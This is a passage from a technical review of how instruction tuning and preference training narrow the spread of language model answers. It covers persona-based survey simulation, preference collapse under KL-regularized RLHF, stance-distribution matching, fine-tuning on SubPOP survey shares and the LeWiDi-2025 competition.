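OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers. The gap between A and B was only 6.50 when the prompt stated no target, so the instruction to vary the answers had made GPT-4o more certain of A, as if the instruction served only to identify the more common option.

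The researchers also had GPT-4o try to choose at random by picking a number between 0 and 1, then answering A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. But the numbers it picked were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so the procedure always led to A.

For eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, the answers' average total variation distance (TVD) from five target distributions ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When GPT-4o wrote a list of 20 answers or stated the percentages, the average was 0.03. This contrast exaggerates the model's knowledge, because the prompt already contains the target and the model can describe it by doing little more than repeating it. The coin experiment has the same limitation.

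The researchers compared three base models with their tuned versions to see what tuning contributes. For reference, the average TVD across the five targets is 0.18 for an even split and 0.54 for a model that always gives the most likely answer.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On average, the base models matched the stated distributions no better than an even split would, so they can't follow one reliably either. They did somewhat better than an even split on the 70/30 target and on one with two peaks, so the instructions had some influence. After tuning, Qwen2.5 always gave a single answer, but tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised training without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect.

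Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found the same direction of change in a larger set of models. Ansari asked for a random number and avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling. Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with numbers from 1 to 30, the TVD from an even split rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, because the tuned version put almost all its probability on 17. The result is good evidence that tuning concentrates answers. It does not support the claim that base models know how opinions divide, because the correct distribution for this request is an even one.

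### Ruling out other causes

Instruction-tuned models have had more training than base models, and extra training of any kind might explain their larger errors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of additional tokens, without instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder's average error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned model's was 0.540.

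Prompts are another possible cause, since the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models received an ordinary chat request. The experiment with scaled weight changes, which the SimBench discussion introduced, keeps the prompt fixed and varies only the weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the released tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ goes a quarter further from the base model than the released model does.

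| Share of the weight change | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, finished assistant | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

For Qwen2.5, the probability of the leading answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 as the error increased. The released Qwen2.5 assistant had an error of 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 with a chat request, so the prompt format explains part of the earlier difference, but most of it comes from the weights.

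The matched pairs in these tests have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024. The researchers also tested five larger or newer tuned models, without base versions for comparison. Averaging the published results for each model gives errors from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B. On a 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 answered A 77% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always chose 47 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. The problem therefore persisted in these models, though its severity varied a lot.

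### A hundred personas or one direct question

Simulated surveys usually depend on a model's ability to produce a spread of opinion, which is weaker than its ability to describe one. A researcher describes many imaginary people to a model, collects one answer from each and tallies the answers. The same study tried this with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales, using 100 personas that each had an age, sex, race, education, income and party. The average TVD from the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single prompt that asked for the percentages directly, without personas.

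The error was 0.48 even when the researchers copied the attributes of real respondents to each question, so the wrong mix of personas wasn't the reason for it. They also put 20 of the questions to five personas each and repeated every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A real person would probably repeat an answer too, but a description with six attributes fits many people who disagree with one another, and the model gives one answer for all of them.

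Asking GPT-4o directly for percentages was more accurate than using personas, even on the 25 questions where its stated percentages were least accurate. The average error on those questions was 0.34 for stated percentages and 0.49 for personas. Stated percentages were also more accurate for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with errors of 0.24 to 0.29 across the full set of questions, compared with 0.44 to 0.53 for personas.

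Some projects need individual answers, for example when simulated people have to talk to one another. For these, the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. The earlier work on option order suggests that the error may have fallen only because averaging over different orders pushes the total towards an even split. Two checks suggest this isn't the whole explanation. In two smaller Qwen models, the new totals were closer to the model's own stated percentages than to an even split. In GPT-4o, the gaps between Democrats and Republicans also correlated better with the real ones (0.68, up from 0.57). The paper doesn't report how close an even split would have come to the survey, so it is hard to say how good an error of 0.36 is.

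### Which stage of training removes the spread

Ai2 released versions of OLMo 2 from each stage of training, so readers can see where the spread disappears. On the invented targets, the 7-billion-parameter model's error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures can't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone.

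In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a different pattern in the newer Olmo 3, which also has 7 billion parameters. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. To measure variety, they converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and averaged the distances between the answers. Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Ai2 made the four "RL-Zero" versions and two later updates by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

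| Olmo 3 version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Nearly all of Think's loss came during instruction tuning, while Instruct lost a large part later, during DPO. Both models were trained with the same methods but on different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by only two models, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine when variety disappears.

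The two versions aren't independent, though, because Ai2 started Instruct's training from the Think model that had just finished instruction tuning. The broader data then restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost, which is encouraging because it means a later stage of training can bring some back.

Reinforcement learning did little damage to the base model's variety when Ai2 applied it directly to make the RL-Zero models. This result bears on the suspicion that rewarding checkable answers destroys a model's variety. The damage may have been small partly because the training changed the model less overall. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On one set of school mathematics problems, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original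 variety from Instruct, which still had some left before that step.

Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't make its final answers more varied. The loss of variety was already in the weights, so users can't undo it by asking for a direct answer.

Less variety can be an improvement when some of the original answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers to one set of programming problems, just 38% of the loss of variety remained. Opinion questions have no correct answers to separate out.

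### Viewpoints in free-text answers

Think lost even more variety, 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Wording and meaning can change separately from opinion, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. Think's PRISM answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Instruct's didn't, which suggests that its answers had converged on one position as well as one way of expressing it. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency.

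They didn't compare the answers with what people think. A base model's answers might vary in ways unrelated to public opinion, and losing that kind of variety would do no harm. They also ran all the models at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 that Ai2 recommends for the base model, which probably made the base model's answers less varied than usual.

Grief-Albert and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that post-trained models leave out part of the range of human viewpoints on open questions. This finding concerns Overton pluralism, which is whether a response covers the views people hold, rather than whether answers vary. A model that always writes the same balanced paragraph about abortion might cover every major view, but comparing its repeated answers would show no variety. If a model instead takes a different side each time, its answers vary, but each one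 leaves out the other views. Surveys with fixed options can't distinguish these cases because each answer has to be a single choice.

### What tuned models still know

If tuning erased information about how people's opinions divide, tuned models should be worse than base models at stating percentages. In the Pew comparison, two of the three tuned models were better, and the third was only slightly worse. The ability to describe a distribution also exists before tuning. When the Llama 3.1 8B base model wrote lists of 20 answers to match the invented targets, its errors averaged 0.08, compared with 0.19 for its single answers. The tuned version's lists had an average error of 0.06.

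Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge against ten large data collections about the United States population, on subjects such as income, health, drug use and party identification. A typical question is whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. On their scale, an even split scores 0 and a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the real one scores 100. They compared base and tuned versions of the same models and found that tuning made no substantial difference overall, since some models improved and others got worse.

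Models again did better when they stated a probability than when they answered the question. On the simpler tasks, the best tuned model scored 41 when it chose a probability range, such as "0%–5%". The best score from the token probabilities of the answers was 22.

None of these scores is high. On a selection of harder tasks, which give several details about a person, a model that always answered with the national rate would score 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if they used this as the zero point, every model's score would drop to nearly zero. Both base and tuned models may therefore be roughly accurate about how a whole country divides but much less accurate about how the split changes from one group to another.

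## How preference training turns a small majority into a near-certain answer

Preference training can make a model give almost everyone the same answer even when every step works as intended. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model trained on their choices may give the first answer 98% of the time.

### From votes to rewards

In RLHF, developers train a reward model whose scores fit the annotators' pooled choices between pairs of answers. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

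$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A unanimous preference would need an infinite gap. The size of the gap in a well-fitted reward model therefore still reflects the 60/40 split.

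The best-fitting gap depends on whether the data keep every vote or only the majority's choice. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, it is 0.41. With only the majority's choice, a larger gap always fits that pair better, and only conflicting choices on similar pairs or an early end to training will limit it. Majority voting also exaggerates the lead. An answer that 60% of people prefer wins about 68% of random five-person panels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.77.

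### From rewards to answers

A model that simply maximized its reward would always give the higher-scoring answer, even if only 51% of annotators preferred it. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is usually the base model after instruction tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

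Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Some papers use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) The policy that solves this problem, meaning the best possible distribution over answers, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

Preference training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If annotators prefer one of two answers 60/40, training multiplies the starting odds of that answer by $1.5^\beta$. For a model that starts with both answers equally likely, $\beta = 1$ gives 60/40, while $\beta = 10$ gives odds of about 58 to 1, or 98/2. DPO's objective has the same optimum.

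The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A if 60% of annotators prefer it.

| Starting model's share of A | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |

A strong penalty preserves the model's initial lean, while a weak one magnifies the majority. Choosing a value in between doesn't generally make the model match the annotators. A model with a starting share of 20% would match them at a $\beta$ of about 4.4, but one starting at 80% would not match them at any positive value. The formula also assumes that training is ideal and runs to its end, so a model whose training stops early may be less one-sided than the table suggests.

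### Preference collapse

The bottom row of the table is close to what Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If the starting model almost never gives a particular answer, the trained model will almost never give it either, however many people prefer it. This happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same general family doesn't prevent it.

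Under the formula, the majority answer can lose, although the term suggests that it always wins. In the bottom row at $\beta = 1$, the answer that 60% of annotators prefer disappears.

To check whether starting models are really this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a text 1,024 times less likely, so two answers that both recommend coffee could have a 99.9/0.1 split. The results show that starting models strongly favor some texts over others, but they are weaker evidence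 that the models favor some opinions as strongly, because many texts can express the same opinion.

The proposed correction, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for answers that the model seldom gives:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Averaged over all answers, the bonus is the entropy of the model's distribution. Maximizing the reward plus this bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so a reward gap of 0.41 between two answers produces a 60/40 split whatever the starting model preferred. The split is 60/40 only if the bonus has a weight of exactly 1. Doubling the weight would give 55/45, and halving it would give 69/31.

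The pure form of the method failed on real text, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the bonus rewards the model for producing them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

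This version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Because the divergence is measured against the reward model rather than the annotators, the improvement would carry over to people's opinions only if the reward model represented them accurately.

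### When the target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study the same objective more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They identify two common conditions under which training's target distribution is itself concentrated. One is a weak penalty, as in the column for $\beta = 10$ above. The other is equal rewards, which occur in RLVR whenever a program accepts several solutions.

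When two answers earn equal rewards, the rewards cancel out of the formula and leave the starting odds unchanged. If a model begins by choosing one of two correct solutions 95% of the time, the optimum is still 95/5, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues report that targets tend to be concentrated under these conditions with either direction of the KL divergence, which is a further reason to doubt that "mode-seeking" training alone explains the loss of spread.

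A proposed fix, called MARA, is designed to cover all high-reward answers evenly. Reported results show better variety and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. This helps when searching for different good solutions, but it would turn a 60/40 preference into 50/50 if the method counted both answers as good.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing an answer's reward by the probability that the model already gives it. This increases the reward for rare answers, and training settles when probabilities are proportional to the original rewards, so rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 give a 60/40 split. Bradley–Terry rewards don't fit this method directly, because only the differences between them are meaningful. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 describe the same preference as 1.41 and 1, but the first pair would produce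 a 100/0 split and the second about 59/41.

### Do reward models register disagreement?

These calculations all assume that the reward gap reflects how strongly people disagree, which a reward model can hardly learn from one majority label per pair. The discarded minority votes often concern matters that developers care about. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about refusals on grounds of safety or ability, and even about which of two refusals was better. If developers keep only the majority's choice, they train the reward model as if the annotators had agreed on when and how to refuse.

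*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares human ratings of answers to open-ended requests with scores from reward models, language models and models used as judges. All three matched the human ratings much less closely when annotators disagreed about an answer. The paper suggests this is because developers train these models mostly on examples on which annotators largely agree. Some of the drop would probably occur even with a perfect reward model, because an average of a few conflicting ratings is a less reliable target than an average of similar ones.

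In the same tests, reward models also gave clearly different scores to answers that people had rated about equally good. Training on those scores would magnify a preference that the annotators never expressed and so reduce the spread of the model's answers.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the Artificial Hivemind paper's better-known claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They argue that much of the similarity arises because the answers all respond to the same prompt, and that different prompting reliably increases variety. They re-examine three of the paper's results, but not the comparison with annotators' ratings.

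### Training a model towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how training a model to favour one side of a disagreement affects its grasp of the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 two-option questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. The questions cover six value dimensions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and its options represent a preference for predictability or for flexibility. Other dimensions include individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy versus equal standing.

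The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension, for 12 runs per model and method. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 directly on the chosen answers, and also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

They measured three things on the test questions:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
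- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to take either side. It has to succeed for both sides.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which option matches a stated principle, again for both sides.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 after direct training on the chosen answers. The default starts at 50% because the averages include runs in both directions.

| | Before training | After training |
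|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% |

The new default also spread to topics left out of the training. On questions about both work and family, the trained models chose the favoured side 99% of the time.

A model trained with DPO can have a one-sided default without such a large loss of steerability. The default became almost completely one-sided at every setting, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell below 25% only at $\beta = 20$.

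The 0.9% figure also makes Llama seem less able to take the opposing side than it was, because the model could often still argue for an option it could no longer choose. When Llama was asked to take the opposing side in its own words, a judge model rated how well it followed the instruction from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still leaned towards the requested side.

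The RLHF results are harder to interpret. The default moved further towards the trained side as $\beta$ increased, from 52% at $\beta = 5$ to 92% at $\beta = 1000$. In multiple-choice tests, steerability also fell faster at higher values. But in free-text answers, steerability was worse at $\beta = 10$ (4.31) than at $\beta = 1000$ (5.38), which conflicts with the idea that weaker penalties always do more damage. The multiple-choice results are also less reliable here because the researchers had trained Llama to answer in whole sentences but tested it on the letters "A" and "B", which received only 13% to 41% of its probability on average after RLHF.

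### Flipped preference labels

Real annotators rarely all agree, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after flipping the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The second column of this table shows the average of the published results for the 12 reward models in each condition, tested on new questions about familiar topics.

| Labels for and against the trained side | Reward model scores the majority side higher | Default on the trained side, β = 5 | Default on the trained side, β = 1000 |
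|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 98% | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 97% | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 69% | 47% | 70% |

When a quarter of the labels went against the majority side, the reward models still scored that side higher on nearly every question. They had learned the majority's rule and applied it even where a flipped label might have favoured the other side. When 55% of the labels favoured the majority side, the models favoured it on 69% of questions.

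The reward gaps were smaller when annotators disagreed more. The median gap was between 0.08 and 0.50 for unanimous labels, between 0.03 and 0.26 for 75/25 labels, and at most 0.01 for 55/45 labels. A high $\beta$ then removes most of this difference from the model's answers. At $\beta = 1000$, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

The 70% in the last row is the share of questions on which the model favours the majority side. Its answer to any one of them may still be nearly certain rather than split 70/30. The researchers also flipped the preferred answer for whole questions instead of mixing votes on the same question, so the experiment shows how a reward model generalizes from conflicting examples, but not what it would learn from seeing that 11 of 20 people preferred one answer.

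### Recognition training

A model that fails to take the opposing side may be unable to tell which answer that side would give, or it may recognize the answer and still choose the other one. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognize the opposing side's answer. They then trained the Llama models from the first table on only one task, matching answers to stated principles, for both sides.

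Recognition returned to 94% and steerability to 95%, mostly within a few updates. The model's default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions, although this share dropped to 35% in one of the 12 runs. A model can therefore keep a strong default and still adopt other views on request. The quick recovery also suggests that the earlier training had made knowledge of the opposing side hard to access but had not erased it.

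The experiment doesn't prove that steering failed because recognition failed. The prompts for the two tasks are worded almost alike, so training on one may have directly improved performance on the other. Also, before any training, Llama could follow both sides on more questions (88%) than it could recognize both sides on (76%).

A second test weakens the link further. The researchers trained Llama towards the views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using Pew survey questions on which the two groups' majorities disagree. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

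### Why this isn't a model of deployed assistants

Dierking and colleagues say that their setup doesn't represent deployed systems, whose developers usually train for many goals and values at once. Each of their runs trained repeatedly on a few hundred questions about a single value, and except in the runs with flipped labels, every preferred answer took the same side. Ordinary preference training also rewards accuracy, clarity and following instructions. A request to argue for an unpopular view is an instruction, so some of that training should protect steerability.

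GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant before the researchers trained it, yet they report that it and the other two models were highly steerable towards either side at that point. Commercial post-training had evidently not reduced GPT-4.1 mini's steerability the way one-sided training did within a few epochs.

Milder losses are still plausible. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. The experiment isolates a mechanism that could contribute to this difference, but we can't estimate from its percentages how much it contributes.

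### Stance-distribution matching

To keep the benefits of reward training without a one-sided default, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each view should appear. Their objective adds a second penalty to the standard one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of views in the model's answers, $q$ is the developer's target distribution, and a smaller $\eta$ enforces the target more strictly. The researchers prove that the optimum differs from that of standard RLHF only in how often each view appears. The relative proportions of answers that express the same view stay the same.

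In the 60/40 example, if the model starts at 50/50 and $\beta = 10$, standard training gives 98/2. Adding a 60/40 target gives about 68/32 with $\eta = 1$ and 61/39 with $\eta = 0.1$. With $\eta = 1$, the minority answer keeps at least 31% however weak the original penalty becomes, whereas standard training would push it towards zero.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model as a judge. The judge first picks out the prompts that concern the chosen value. The model being trained writes eight answers to each of these prompts, and the judge rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Training then rewards positions that have been too rare in recent answers and penalizes those that have been too common.

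Dierking and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two runs, each rewarding one side of one value and setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the default on the rewarded value rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the default rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

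These results are preliminary. The same judge model guided the training and scored the outcome. The researchers compared the trained model with the model before training, not with one trained with the reward but no target distribution. They also invented the target distributions instead of taking them from a survey.

The method's larger limitation for reproducing human disagreement is that it pools answers across all questions about a value. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, so everyone who asked a given question would get the same answer. The researchers defend pooling on the grounds that users rarely need one request to produce a different stance each time.

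## Fine-tuning on the full distribution of human answers

Preference training pushes a model towards the answers that annotators reward. Researchers have also trained models to reproduce the distribution of people's answers, using survey results and the labels of individual annotators. This brings the models' answers much closer to people's on new questions from similar surveys, and it nearly closes the gap between an assistant and its base model. It is less clear how far the training carries over to other tasks, or whether an assistant should answer this way.

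### What the training target rewards

Suppose 60% of annotators call a tweet offensive and 40% don't. Let $p$ be the share of "offensive" in the training data and $q$ the model's probability for that label. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

If developers keep only the majority label, $p = 1$ and the loss is $-\ln q$, which keeps falling as the model's probability $q$ for that label approaches 1. If they keep the shares, $p = 0.6$. The slope of the loss is then $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is lowest.

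| Model's probability for "offensive" | Loss on the majority label | Loss on the 60/40 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

For a 60/40 human split, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on the shares is 0.67, the entropy of the split in natural logarithms. Subtracting that constant from the loss gives the forward KL divergence, so the same prediction minimizes both. Developers can also train on the individual votes, since six examples labelled "offensive" and four labelled "not offensive" have the same average loss as one 60/40 example.

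A model trained on majority labels may still spread its probability across several labels when the majority label is hard to predict. That spread reflects uncertainty about which label most annotators chose, not how many annotators disagreed with it. When the majority label is obvious, the ideal output under this training is 100% for that label, whether annotators split 60/40 or 95/5 on the tweet.

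Keeping every vote doesn't help if the loss function is wrong. Under absolute error, each "offensive" vote adds a loss of $1-q$ and each "not offensive" vote adds a loss of $q$. The average loss is $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.6 - 0.2q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so the model again learns to give "offensive" a probability of 1. Cross-entropy avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true shares gives the lowest expected loss.

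### SubPOP

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the share of respondents who chose each answer in American opinion polls. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA leaves out. Each question comes with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hispanic Americans and atheists, which makes about 70,000 combinations of question and group.

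The prompt identifies the group by including an earlier survey question and its answer, such as "South" for where the respondent lives. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer letters to reduce their forward KL divergence from the distribution of the group's real answers.

The researchers tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey run by a different organization. They measured Wasserstein distance, so the figures below can't be compared with TVDs. The table shows how each training target affected the base model Llama-2-7B.

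| Training target | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only ("one-hot") | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| *For comparison: even split* | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| *For comparison: the same respondents, resampled* | 0.031 | 0.033 |

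Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions were barely better than assuming an even split between the answers. Training on the most common answer helped only a little, while all three versions of training that kept the share of people who gave each answer helped a lot.

Training on exact shares did slightly better than training on copied questions. Suh and colleagues write that rounding can't explain the difference, but they put the rounding error at 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100, and every difference in the table is smaller than that. Based on the cross-entropy calculation, the methods should also give nearly the same results. The practical advantage of exact shares is that one training example replaces 50 or 100.

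The other three models improved too. The distance for the largest, Llama-3-70B, fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on OpinionQA. The paper claims reductions of up to 46% compared with the best prompting method, but its results table shows 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and 34% to 42% on the GSS. Even the smallest distance after fine-tuning is about three times the distance between the respondents and a resample of them.

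### New questions and new groups

None of the test questions appeared in the training data, and the researchers screened the two sets for near-identical wording. The improvement still depended on the topic. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a poll about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns.

For each group, Suh and colleagues calculated the percentage by which training narrowed the gap between the untrained model and the resampled respondents. For Llama-2-7B, training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data. It closed an average of 43% for groups that the training never named, including age groups, although no training prompt mentioned age.

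The training data left out these groups' labels but included their members' answers. People over 65, for example, answered the training polls, and their answers are part of the totals for men, women, Southerners and other groups. A model could also improve on every group just by learning how Americans' answers divide overall.

The researchers tested that possibility by checking whether the label in the prompt made a difference. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, though its training data included only two of them. The base model showed no such pattern. So the label has an effect, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from it. The trained model also predicted the answers of the group "other race" poorly, perhaps because its members have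 so little in common.

### Erased or suppressed?

The experiments described so far started from base models. Suh and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-chat, the assistant Meta made from the same base model using RLHF.

| Wasserstein distance from people | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
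| Difference | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.177 | 0.027 |

Survey training removed 98% of the difference between the base and chat models on OpinionQA and 85% on the GSS. The chat model then did hardly any worse on new OpinionQA questions, as would be expected if RLHF had mostly suppressed the spread of answers rather than erased what the base model used to predict opinions. The remaining difference on the GSS could be a real loss, but it comes from a single pair of models.

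The chat model may have had less to recover than its low starting score suggests. It scored badly because it put most of its probability on one token, such as "A". Some of the improvement from training therefore probably came from correcting a bias toward a particular letter, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found in many models.

Another reason for caution is that the 70,000 training examples contain a lot of information about how Americans divide, which both models could have learned during fine-tuning. They would then reach similar scores even if RLHF had erased everything the chat model knew about those divisions. But the base model's predictions had been little better than an even split, so it isn't obvious that there was much to erase. A better test would be whether the chat model needs more survey data than the base model to reach the same score. Suh and colleagues varied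 the amount of data only for base models, which got 72% to 78% of their improvement from a random quarter of it.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Annotation projects have far fewer people per item than surveys do, but their data often record which annotator gave which label. A model can therefore learn how each annotator tends to label and combine its predictions for them into a distribution. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested both this approach and predicting the distribution directly. It followed the 2023 competition that included the tweet about German tourists.

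The organizers used four datasets:

- 7,036 short exchanges that annotators rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6.
- 18,778 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages, labelled as ironic or not, with about five annotators each from a pool of 506.
- 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 to 5 on whether they are paraphrases.
- 500 MNLI sentence pairs that another set of four people labelled, with more than one label allowed.

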